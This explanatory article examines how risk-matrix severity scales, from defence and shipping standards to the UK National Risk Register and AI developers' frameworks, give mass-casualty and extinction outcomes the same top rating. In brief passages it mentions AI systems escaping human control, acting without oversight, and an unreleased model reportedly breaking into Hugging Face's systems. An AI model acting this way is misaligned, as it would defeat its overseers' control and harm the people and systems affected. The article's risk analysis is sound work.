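# Severity scales whose top category holds both mass-casualty and extinction outcomes

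## How a risk matrix rates severity

A risk matrix is a grid that organisations use to decide which of their risks need attention first. One axis shows how likely an event is and the other shows how severe it would be. The cell where the two meet gives the risk its priority. Severity is rated on an ordered set of levels, or bands, with labels such as "minor" at the bottom and "catastrophic" at the top. The top band normally has a lower limit but no upper limit. A company that counts every loss above $1 billion as catastrophic will therefore give the same severity rating to a lawsuit that bankrupts it, an accident that kills a million people and the extinction of humanity. In most lines of business nobody would notice, because the worse outcomes never come up. People who assess artificial intelligence do have to consider those outcomes, but they have largely adopted the scales that engineers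 and auditors already used.

### From a list of risks to a grid of priorities

An organisation usually starts with a risk register, a list of its risks with their ratings, owners and planned measures. *Performing a security risk assessment*, from the UK Government Security Group, includes a sample entry for a criminal who uploads a document containing malicious code to a grant management system. The entry rates impact at 3 ("moderate") and likelihood at 4 ("probable"), and the overall score is their product, 12 ("medium"). ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, likewise tells businesses to multiply impact by likelihood and to use the scores to decide which risks to treat first.

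A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a short guide from the UK Ministry of Defence for its project teams, explains how to build one. The designers divide each axis into bands, typically between three and eight. They can define a band by a word ("severe"), an example ("a single death") or a range of numbers (1 to 10 "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries"). An example or figure that fixes what a band means is called an anchor. Without anchors, two assessors can agree completely about an accident and still rate it differently. The designers then give every cell a colour, a score, a class or a word such as "high". One grid that the Ministry reprints from an older British defence standard has four bands of severity, six of likelihood and four classes, from A (most serious) to D (least serious). A catastrophic accident is in class A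 if the assessors expect it at least occasionally, B if they think it remote, and C if they think it rarer still. A negligible accident is in class B at most, even if it happens all the time, and moves to C and then D as it becomes less likely.

In this grid the class determines how senior a manager must approve the risk. Under the UK Government's *Good Practice Guide Risk Reporting*, departments should likewise have processes for escalating risks to the appropriate level of management. The Ministry also expects teams to spend risk-reduction money on the highest-ranked issues. Other organisations attach deadlines to the classes, with a shorter deadline for a red cell than for a yellow one. The people who assign ratings know that they have consequences for them, and the Ministry warns that experts who have seen the grid may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that keep a risk away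 from senior scrutiny.

Class C includes both a catastrophic accident that the assessors consider incredible and a negligible accident that they consider probable. A risk matrix should allow such pairings, because a rare disaster and a common nuisance can carry the same risk. But whether these two do depends on how rare "incredible" is and how bad "catastrophic" is, which the words alone don't specify.

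### Order and distance

Levels defined only in words are ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes without showing how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Multiplying such numbers can therefore rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, so it ranks below a risk with severity 3 and likelihood 2, which scores 6. But if each step on either axis stands for a factor of ten, the first risk is a hundred times as severe and a tenth as likely, which makes it ten times as large as the second.

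Shipping has a cleaner method. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment when it writes rules, and the procedure includes an example matrix in which the two ratings are logarithms. One more point on either axis means ten times more. In Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a proposal by the German government and the International Association of Classification Societies, the relation appears as two formulas:

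SI = 3 + log₁₀(S)

FI = 6 + log₁₀(F)

Here S is the number of deaths, with injuries converted into fractions of a death, and F is the number of such accidents per ship per year. The severity index SI is 1 for minor injuries (0.01 of a death), 2 for severe injuries (0.1), 3 for a single death and 4 for about ten deaths. The frequency index FI runs from 1, for an accident that happens about once in the lifetime of a world fleet of 5,000 ships, to 7, for one that happens about once a month on a single ship.

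Risk in the sense of expected harm is the frequency multiplied by the size of the loss, F × S. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the assessor adds the two indices where ProtectUK's reader would multiply:

FI + SI = 9 + log₁₀(F × S)

An accident that kills ten people and happens once a year among a thousand ships has a frequency index (FI) of 3 and a severity index (SI) of 4, which add up to 7. An accident that severely injures someone and happens once a year among ten ships has FI 5 and SI 2, which also add up to 7. Both come to 0.01 deaths per ship per year. The equal scores therefore reflect equal risk, which multiplying two ordinal numbers can never guarantee.

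Even this version is coarse. The Ministry of Defence points out that when neighbouring bands differ by a factor of ten, risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. For example, a cell for accidents that kill between 1 and 10 people, with a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, covers risks from 0.00001 to 0.001 expected deaths a year. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) uses the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating. In an ordinary cell this compression has a known limit, because severity and probability each have an upper and a lower bound.

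### Which outcome the assessor rates

A real hazard can have many outcomes. A fire, for example, may hurt nobody or kill a crowd. The Ministry of Defence lists this among the weaknesses of the risk matrix, because it can be hard to choose which combination of likelihood and severity to enter. Suppose that of every 100 fires, 90 hurt nobody, nine kill one person and one kills twenty. The expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its size: 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.29 deaths per fire. The fire that kills twenty accounts for more than two-thirds of that figure.

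A matrix normally plots each risk as a single point, and many organisations tell assessors to rate the worst credible outcome, so the rating depends on what the assessor considers realistic. An assessor who finds the twenty-death fire far-fetched will enter a single death and leave most of the expected harm out of the register. One who enters twenty deaths but pairs them with the likelihood of any fire at all will overstate the risk about seventyfold. To guard against the first error, Germany and IACS asked the IMO to add a paragraph telling assessors to pay special attention to extremely rare catastrophic events with no historical data, and not to discard them because of their low frequency. Human extinction fits that description, since nobody could have recorded an earlier case.

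What a team counts as one risk has a similar effect. If it splits a hazard with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 into ten entries of 1 in 1,000 each, every entry drops by one likelihood band, but the total danger stays the same. The Ministry calls this "accident splitting". It adds that a matrix treats issues one at a time and so does not show the total risk, and that ratings from different systems may not be comparable even when the teams used the same grid.

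### The severity ceiling

The Ministry of Defence requires each axis to span the full range of outcomes that people consider possible for the system. An open-ended top band formally meets this requirement because every outcome, however bad, has a cell, but it does not distinguish between the outcomes within it. The band's lower limit acts as a severity ceiling, since any further increase in harm beyond it cannot change the rating.

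The maritime index shows the same effect at lower death tolls. According to the IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, the method arose partly in response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which an offshore platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. The example scale gives that disaster a 4, the same as a sinking that kills ten. The formula gives it 5.2, more than a full step higher. Germany and IACS proposed adding a note under the table suggesting indices above 4 for accidents with more deaths, along with the formula so that users could calculate the index directly. They also wanted the word "example" in bold and underlined, so that users would stop treating the table as a standard. IACS reports in *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) that two IMO committees have since approved a new revision of the guidelines, though the revision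 may not include everything in the proposal.

For ships the ceiling is a modest defect, because the number of people aboard limits the deaths. A disaster that killed 5,000 people on a cruise liner would score 6.7, and it is hard to think of a shipping accident that would score much higher. The defect is more serious for systems without such a limit. On the same formula, the death of all of the roughly eight billion people now alive would score 12.9, nearly nine steps above the top of the printed table. Even a scale with a very high top level can group very different outcomes together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale whose top level for physical harm was ">1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". That level covers everything from a million deaths to eight billion, a factor of 8,000, or almost four tenfold steps.

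Designers leave the top band without an upper limit partly because the scale serves one organisation. *Risk management* (2019), an international standard on assessment techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes evaluation as judging how significant a risk is for the organisation's own objectives and performance thresholds, and it treats the capacity to bear risk as something each organisation determines for itself. From that point of view an upper limit can look pointless, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Any further loss falls on other people and does not appear in the company's accounts.

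The other reason is that the highest rating already triggers the strongest response available. If every risk in the top band goes to the board, and the board then orders a study of each, a finer scale would change nothing. The Ministry's second demand relies on this. A matrix should not be the only technique for examining complex or high-consequence issues, but it can flag them for closer study. The IEC is more cautious still about very novel and uncertain issues where there is little experience to draw on. Conventional techniques may not be useful or meaningful for these, and assessors may need several methods to reach even a partial understanding. A severity ceiling is acceptable for an organisation that follows this advice, but not for one that uses the rating itself to divide money or attention among its top-band risks, because the rating gives it no reason to prioritise preventing eight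 billion deaths over preventing one million.

### Three outcomes that can share the top band

The outcomes in the opening example differ in more than the number of zeros.

| Outcome | Size | Who bears it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-ending loss | The firm's entire value; possibly no deaths | Owners, lenders, staff and customers | Others can take over the firm's work |
| Mass casualties | From about a million deaths to billions | The public, most of whom had no say in the risk | Possible for the survivors, perhaps over generations |
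| Existential catastrophe | Everyone alive, or humanity's prospects for good | All people now living and those who would have come later | None |

A loss that would end a firm is large only relative to that firm. For a start-up, it might be a few million dollars, which a bigger competitor would rate two severity bands lower.

Writers on AI risk disagree about how to distinguish catastrophic from existential outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risk as a subset of it. Under that definition, a severity band that holds both is broad but not mistaken. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two by recovery: a catastrophe threatens massive populations but allows them to recover eventually,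 while an existential catastrophe leaves humanity permanently unable to reach its full potential. The second definition is more useful for setting priorities because it captures a difference beyond the number of deaths. People can rebuild after a disaster, learn from it and record the lesson in a risk register, but extinction leaves no one to do so.

An existential catastrophe does not have to involve mass death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes among such catastrophes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove and the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, described by whether humans survive biologically, whether civilisation keeps its capacities and whether people retain meaningful control over their future. These need not share a common scale, and mortality alone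 cannot measure them. If a matrix's anchors count only deaths, then even with extra bands, a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody might not reach the top band, and an assessor could rate it below a deadly earthquake.

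## Where company and national severity scales stop

Severity scales often reach their top level at a lower death toll than a word like "catastrophic" suggests. In the American military's general safety standard, a single death is enough. The top level starts at four deaths for Sakhalin Energy, the company behind a large oil and gas project in Russia's Far East, and at a little over a thousand for the British government. None of these scales distinguishes between outcomes within its top level.

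### Company and engineering scales

On Sakhalin Energy's risk matrix, an incident reaches level 5, the highest, if it causes "more than three fatalities" or more than US$100 million of direct damage to assets. The Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, would therefore get the same rating as an accident that killed four. The company judges likelihood from past events, which suits gas leaks, dropped loads and helicopter crashes because the oil industry has decades of records on them. This method is much less suited to new hazards, because an event gets a low likelihood if nothing similar has ever happened, even when there are good reasons to expect it.

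MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's system safety standard for aircraft, vehicles, weapons and other equipment, has an even lower ceiling. Its worst category, "catastrophic", starts at one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. The previous version, from 2000, set the financial threshold at $1 million but had the same threshold of one death. The standard is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, refers to it. Slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, an association of American defence companies, mention 62 gaps in the current text and a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F.

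The low threshold matters because the rating decides who may accept a risk. The standard's matrix rates a catastrophic accident as a "medium" risk if engineers consider it "improbable", which the standard suggests should mean less than one chance in a million over the life of an item. Under Pentagon rules, the programme manager can accept a medium risk without going to anyone more senior, whether the fault would kill one mechanic or everyone in a nearby town. However, a programme can ask for approval to use its own definitions, for example if it works on something unusually destructive.

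Aviation has a similar scale. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, includes a severity table in the fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) as an example for airlines and regulators to adapt. Its "catastrophic" level covers the destruction of aircraft or equipment and multiple deaths. This includes both a light aircraft crash that kills the two people aboard and the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583. The accompanying likelihood levels again refer to the past, with descriptions such as "has occurred rarely" and "not known to have occurred".

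### A wider scope with the same ceiling

The scales so far mostly describe damage to people and property near the accident. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a wider scope. It helps organisations assess threats to their information systems, and covers harm to their own operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to "the Nation". Its examples of national harm include damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of a government's ability to keep working.

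This wider scope does not give the scale a higher ceiling. An event has a "high" impact if it could have one severe or catastrophic effect on any of these parties, and a "very high" impact if it could have several. A severe or catastrophic effect can be a major financial loss, major damage to an organisation's assets, the loss of one of its primary functions, or harm to individuals that includes loss of life. A cyberattack that costs one agency a great deal of money and stops it from doing its main job therefore qualifies as "very high". So does an attack that shuts down the country's electricity for a month. NIST also provides scores from 0 to 100, with "very high" running from 96 to 100, but the scores do not correspond to numbers of deaths or dollars. An assessor could give the national blackout 100 and the attack on the agency 96, and the difference would not show how much worse the blackout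 was.

### The UK National Risk Register

A national government might be expected to need a longer scale than a company, since it has a whole population to protect. The UK's register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies the country should prepare for. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. Departments score each risk on seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services, security and economic damage, and combine the scores into one impact level from 1 to 5. The anchors for deaths and cost appear in the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025):

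| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The government appears to have kept these figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, some of the cyberattacks added in 2026 are rated "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. That matches level 3 in the table.

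For levels 1 to 4, each upper limit on deaths is five times the one before, so level *n* ends at 8 × 5ⁿ⁻¹ deaths. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills 840,000 people and the death of everyone alive. If the pattern continued, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, and those two outcomes would be at levels 9 and 14.

The figure of 840,000 deaths comes from a planning scenario on the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* page, in which half the UK's population falls ill with a respiratory disease and 2.5% of those people die. About 1.34 million need hospital treatment. The Cabinet Office assumes that nothing the government or the public does slows the spread, so the figure is not a forecast. The UK government uses the same numbers in a policy paper on pandemic preparedness.

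In 2026 the pandemic shares level 5 with a failure of the water supply. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, which predates the latest edition, describes a regional event in which one or more treatment works fail. Schools, hospitals and prisons struggle until they get water from elsewhere. Water companies in England aim to provide an alternative supply within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office does not estimate deaths, but the loss of one region's water would have to kill hundreds of thousands of people to match the pandemic, and nothing in the scenario suggests a toll close to that.

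In a single revision, the impact rating for water failure rose from 1, the bottom of the scale, in the 2025 edition to 5, the top. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the change to further analysis, which showed much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. An outage that affected hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasted for weeks or months, could overwhelm the usual response, and the authorities might have to consider evacuation. These are good reasons for a higher rating, but water failure now has the same impact rating as an event that could kill more than one in every hundred people in the country.

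BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity managers, identifies water failure and a pandemic as the most severe risks in the new edition. Both have a potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood, so they share a cell of the matrix, and a reader could not tell from the matrix alone which threatened more lives.

This may do little harm in emergency planning. A planner who reads the two scenarios will see that one needs water tankers and the other needs vaccines and hospital beds. The UK government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or power loss, so that it can respond even to an event nobody listed. However, it tells businesses and emergency planners that its standard scales allow them to compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions, and the scales do not allow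 that within level 5, at least for threats to life.

### Extremes left out before scoring

The register's choice of scenarios, as well as its ceiling, keeps extreme outcomes out. Assessors rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the register's version of the worst credible outcome, which excludes highly unlikely variations of a risk. For an aviation accident, the UK government plans for a collision between an airliner and a business jet above a city. A collision between two of the largest airliners would be worse, but the government treats it as a less likely variation.

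The choice of scenario can change a rating far more than this. In the 2025 edition, the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory had an impact rating of 2, which corresponds to between 9 and 40 deaths. That makes sense if the assessors assumed responders would contain the release. But the same accident could start a pandemic, which would belong at level 5, and a reader who sees only the 2 can't tell that.

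There are practical reasons for the rule. An emergency service cannot train for every conceivable disaster, and preparing for the most extreme version of each risk would use money that could protect people from more likely disasters. The UK government describes the aim as proportionate and effective preparation. But the rule excludes extinction before anyone applies the severity scale. Adding levels 6 to 14 would not include it unless the government also changed the instructions on which scenarios to rate.

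AI has no impact rating on the register's matrix. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately. According to the 2025 edition, the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems so widespread and lasting. Officials use methods from futures research and systems thinking instead. AI does enter the main register indirectly, for example when it makes cyberattacks faster and easier. The government also told Parliament, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that its science and technology department keeps an AI risk register with scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. The government therefore does consider such scenarios, but the national matrix cannot be used to compare them with a pandemic.

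### Why the scales stop where they do

These scales stop where they do partly because people design them to sort the cases that experience leads them to expect. Most entries in an oil company's register concern injuries, leaks and damaged equipment, so the company has no use for a scale that distinguishes a million deaths from a billion. Governments also rely on the past. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, specialists set likelihood ratings from historical data and refine them in discussion. Participants then vote on the impact of each hazard by order of magnitude, from "limited" to "catastrophic".

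Records of past events are valuable where they exist, and they help keep assessors from overrating whatever has frightened them most recently. But if a disaster would be both new and extremely large, the lack of earlier cases lowers its likelihood rating and the scale's ceiling limits its severity rating, so the risk looks smaller than it is. The lowest level of the UK's likelihood scale also covers every probability below 0.2%, so a 1 in 1,000 event and a 1 in a billion event get the same score.

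The second reason, given in the IEC's standard, is that an organisation assesses risks to its own objectives. Even governments do this. The UK government mainly scores effects within the UK, even for events that happen abroad. Both the 2025 and the 2026 editions of its register give an impact of 4 to a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, although a nuclear war between other countries could kill millions of people. The entry therefore ranks below the water failure in the 2026 matrix. That may be right for a guide to emergencies at home, but it would be absurd as a ranking of how bad the two events would be for the people who suffered them.

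The third reason is that a company's losses stop at what it owns. Limited liability protects its shareholders in a similar way, since they cannot normally lose more than they invested. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out what this does to safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" when it does not have enough money to pay the full damages a court could award against it. Suppose it spends *x* on precautions, which reduces the probability of an accident to *p(x)*. The accident would cause harm *h*, and the company has assets *y*. Society as a whole does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimises

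x + p(x) × h

A company that had to pay for all the harm would make the same choice. But if *h* is larger than *y*, the most it can pay is *y*, so the cost it actually faces is

x + p(x) × y

A company that can lose less than the harm it might cause spends less on precautions. For example, a company that owns $2 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that halved this chance for $10 million a year would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, fifty times its cost. But it would reduce the company's expected payout only from $2 million to $1 million a year, so an owner who looked only at the accounts would not buy it.

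A severity scale that stops at the loss of the firm has the same flaw as the second formula. Once the harm exceeds *y*, the assessor enters the top level, and any further harm leaves the rating unchanged. The scale accurately measures what the company stands to lose, but it is misleading when the company uses it to decide how much protection everyone else should get.

A negligence rule can reduce the problem but not remove it. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it took the precautions the court considers reasonable. Suppose the company owns $15 billion and the court would expect it to have the safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the expected payout by only $7.5 million, less than it costs. Under negligence, it would remove the full $15 million, so the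 company would buy it. With assets of $2 billion, however, the company would save only $2 million even under negligence and still wouldn't buy the safeguard. Shavell had earlier given the inability to pay as one reason for governments to regulate safety directly instead of relying on lawsuits alone.

### Why a low ceiling can suit an oil company

An oil company can reasonably cap its severity scale at four deaths, because an accident that might kill four people already calls for its strongest response. An extra level for forty deaths would change little. Most people who use the matrix are deciding about everyday work, and they need to distinguish a minor injury from a permanent disability much more often than a large disaster from an enormous one.

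The company also has tools other than the matrix. After Piper Alpha, Britain required operators of offshore installations to produce a safety case, a detailed argument that they have identified the major hazards and controlled them. Engineers can calculate how many people a fire or explosion might kill and how often, so they can distinguish an accident that kills four people from one that kills 167. If the company uses that calculation to decide where to put the living quarters and how many lifeboats the platform needs, it matters little that both accidents are rated 5 in the register.

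The prospect of financial loss is a less certain safeguard, but it often works for large companies. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed 11 people, polluted the Gulf of Mexico and cost BP about $65 billion, mostly in clean-up, penalties and compensation. BP paid and survived, although the total was 650 times Sakhalin Energy's threshold for damage to assets. A company of that size has a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, even if its matrix cannot show how expensive one would be. A small operator that would go bankrupt after the first billion has much less reason, so the argument also depends on regulators and insurance.

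All of this assumes that the harm has a physical limit. An accident on an oil platform can kill the people on board and their rescuers, and the oil can ruin a coastline, but most of the world is out of reach. The worst accident is therefore not much worse than the minimum for the top category, similar accidents have usually happened before, and the rest of society is still there to investigate, pay for repairs and change the rules.

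A company whose product could harm everyone cannot make that assumption. If an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus, or escaped human control and could not be stopped, the harm would extend beyond the company's premises and its country's borders. The company itself would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy, and in the worst case no court would be left to award damages. Its engineers would have no earlier cases from which to judge how likely such an event is.

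The company has every reason to prevent such a disaster, because the disaster would destroy the company too, but a ruinous lawsuit would also destroy it. If both have the top severity rating and the lawsuit is more likely, the matrix will rank the lawsuit higher, and a company that follows the matrix will deal with the lawsuit first. The matrix can still be adequate for office fires and contract disputes. To rate the harm its product could do to the rest of the world, the company needs a measure that does not depend on its own size. AI developers have begun to write separate definitions of catastrophic harm for this purpose.

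## How AI companies and laws define catastrophic harm

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Most of these rely on a definition of catastrophic or severe harm, and California and New York have written one into law. The thresholds vary widely. In California 51 deaths are enough, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set its own threshold at thousands. None of the definitions has an upper limit, so each puts human extinction in the same category as an event that barely meets its threshold.

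### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI added that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". It therefore deliberately put extinction in the same category as a very expensive accident.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Thousands" is more precise than the "many" of the 2023 definition, but the new definition no longer mentions existential risk. Extinction still qualifies because it would kill far more than thousands, while an existential catastrophe in which nobody dies may not. For example, a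 permanent dictatorship that ruled with the help of AI would have counted under the 2023 definition whatever its death toll. Under the 2025 definition, it counts only if it also causes enough deaths, injuries or economic loss. OpenAI still tracks one route to such an outcome, AI that improves itself, and lists the loss of human control among its dangers.

OpenAI (2026) gave the third definition in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. The framework covers "systemic risks", including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the 2025 definition means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the new thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200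 times lower for money.

The new framework did not replace the old one. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and warns that it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". The company therefore has two thresholds, and the Piper Alpha accident, which killed 167 people, would be well above one and far below the other.

The higher bar may still change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the framework no longer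 fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still judged Astra by the 2025 cybersecurity threshold.

### Anthropic's definition

The first Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was published in September 2023 and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no numerical minimum. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the worst harms that advanced AI might do, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as its two examples. Anthropic addresses the figures in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

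One of the policy's thresholds does specify a scale of harm. It concerns AI that could substitute for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and applies to weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match the threat more closely. Governments have confirmed about seven million deaths from COVID-19, and estimates of the true toll run from about 15 million to nearly 30 million. In deaths, this threshold is more than 100,000 times California's minimum. The death of everyone would still be several hundred times, perhaps a thousand times, as large as the smallest qualifying event.

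Anthropic's comparison to COVID-19 covers only novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and gives no example. An assessor could reasonably apply the same comparison to known weapons, but could also choose a much smaller level of harm.

### What the laws and other developers count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most capable AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack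 or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Californian law does not count a fall in share value as a loss of property, so a scandal that destroys a developer's market value is not a catastrophe under the law. The same scandal would reach the top band of an ordinary company's risk matrix. To that extent, the law separates harm to the firm from harm to everyone else.

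New York's RAISE Act originally set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures. Giving the two states a common standard was a sensible reason for the change, but the change was not based on how bad 50 deaths are compared with 100.

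The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a significant impact on the EU market, which can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

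Other developers also give no figure for catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to harm "at severe scale". Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with moderate skills. xAI's framework of August 2025 set one of its limits as a response rate, requiring its model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test.

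| Document | Term | Minimum human harm | Minimum economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No general figure; COVID-19 for novel weapons | No figure |
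| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |

On the UK's national register, 50 deaths or a loss of $1 billion would each be a "moderate" emergency, level 3 of 5. The world's population is about eight billion, so a category that starts at 50 deaths and includes extinction covers a factor of 160 million, or a little over eight orders of magnitude. OpenAI's 2025 definition, if it starts at 2,000 deaths, still covers more than six and a half orders of magnitude.

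A disaster has to meet only one of the two legal minimums, so it can qualify without hurting anyone. The malware NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. A similar attack by an AI model would probably meet California's definition but be much too small for OpenAI's 2025 one.

Some very large harms may not qualify. California's figures, like those in OpenAI's legal framework, apply to a single incident. If a model contributed to 10,000 deaths over years, each in an unrelated accident, no incident would reach the 51-death minimum. A gradual loss of human control over government and the economy could stay below the minimum in the same way, even if it became permanent.

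### A threshold is not a scale

Unlike a severity scale, a threshold only divides outcomes into two groups. California's figure of 50 determines which risks a large developer must address in its published framework. The developer must describe how it assesses and reduces those risks whether the possible toll is 60 or six billion, so the category's width does no harm for this purpose.

Problems start when a company uses "catastrophic" as a severity rating in its risk register. Suppose a developer lists three risks: a cyberattack that would kill 60 people, an engineered pandemic that would kill 20 million, and a loss of control that would kill everyone. All three are catastrophic under California's definition. If they all get the top severity rating, the register can rank them only by likelihood. If their yearly probabilities are 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the cyberattack would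 rank first and the loss of control last. Ranking them by expected deaths per year, which are 0.6, 2,000 and 80,000, would reverse that order.

SB 53 allows developers to set several tiers of threshold for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the law doesn't require them to make the mistake of grouping mass-casualty and extinction outcomes together. However, the tiers developers use mostly measure something other than the size of the disaster.

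### Tiers that measure capability

In 2023, OpenAI began rating its models on four levels, from "low" to "critical", for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action by the model. The levels describe what a model can do, not how severe the resulting harm would be. In cybersecurity, a "medium" model makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by saving them more than half their time on important tasks. A "high" model can find weaknesses in well-protected systems and show how to exploit them without human help. A "critical" model can do this for all software. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or lower.

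The second version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can help a person with basic training make a known weapon. A Critical model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole process of making a biological weapon when connected to laboratory equipment.

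The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI describes Tiers 2 and 3 in almost the same words as its older High and Critical levels. Tier 3 for cyberattacks also repeats the older Critical description. OpenAI therefore uses the same upper tiers with a definition that starts at 50 deaths and one that starts at thousands, which suggests that the tiers do not measure how many people a model could harm.

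Measuring capability makes sense because a developer can test whether a model finds unknown software flaws, but not how many people an attack would kill. The death toll depends on who attacks, what they attack and how well the defenders respond. The EU's code therefore requires signatories to define their tiers by what a model can do, and lets them add estimates of risk or other measures.

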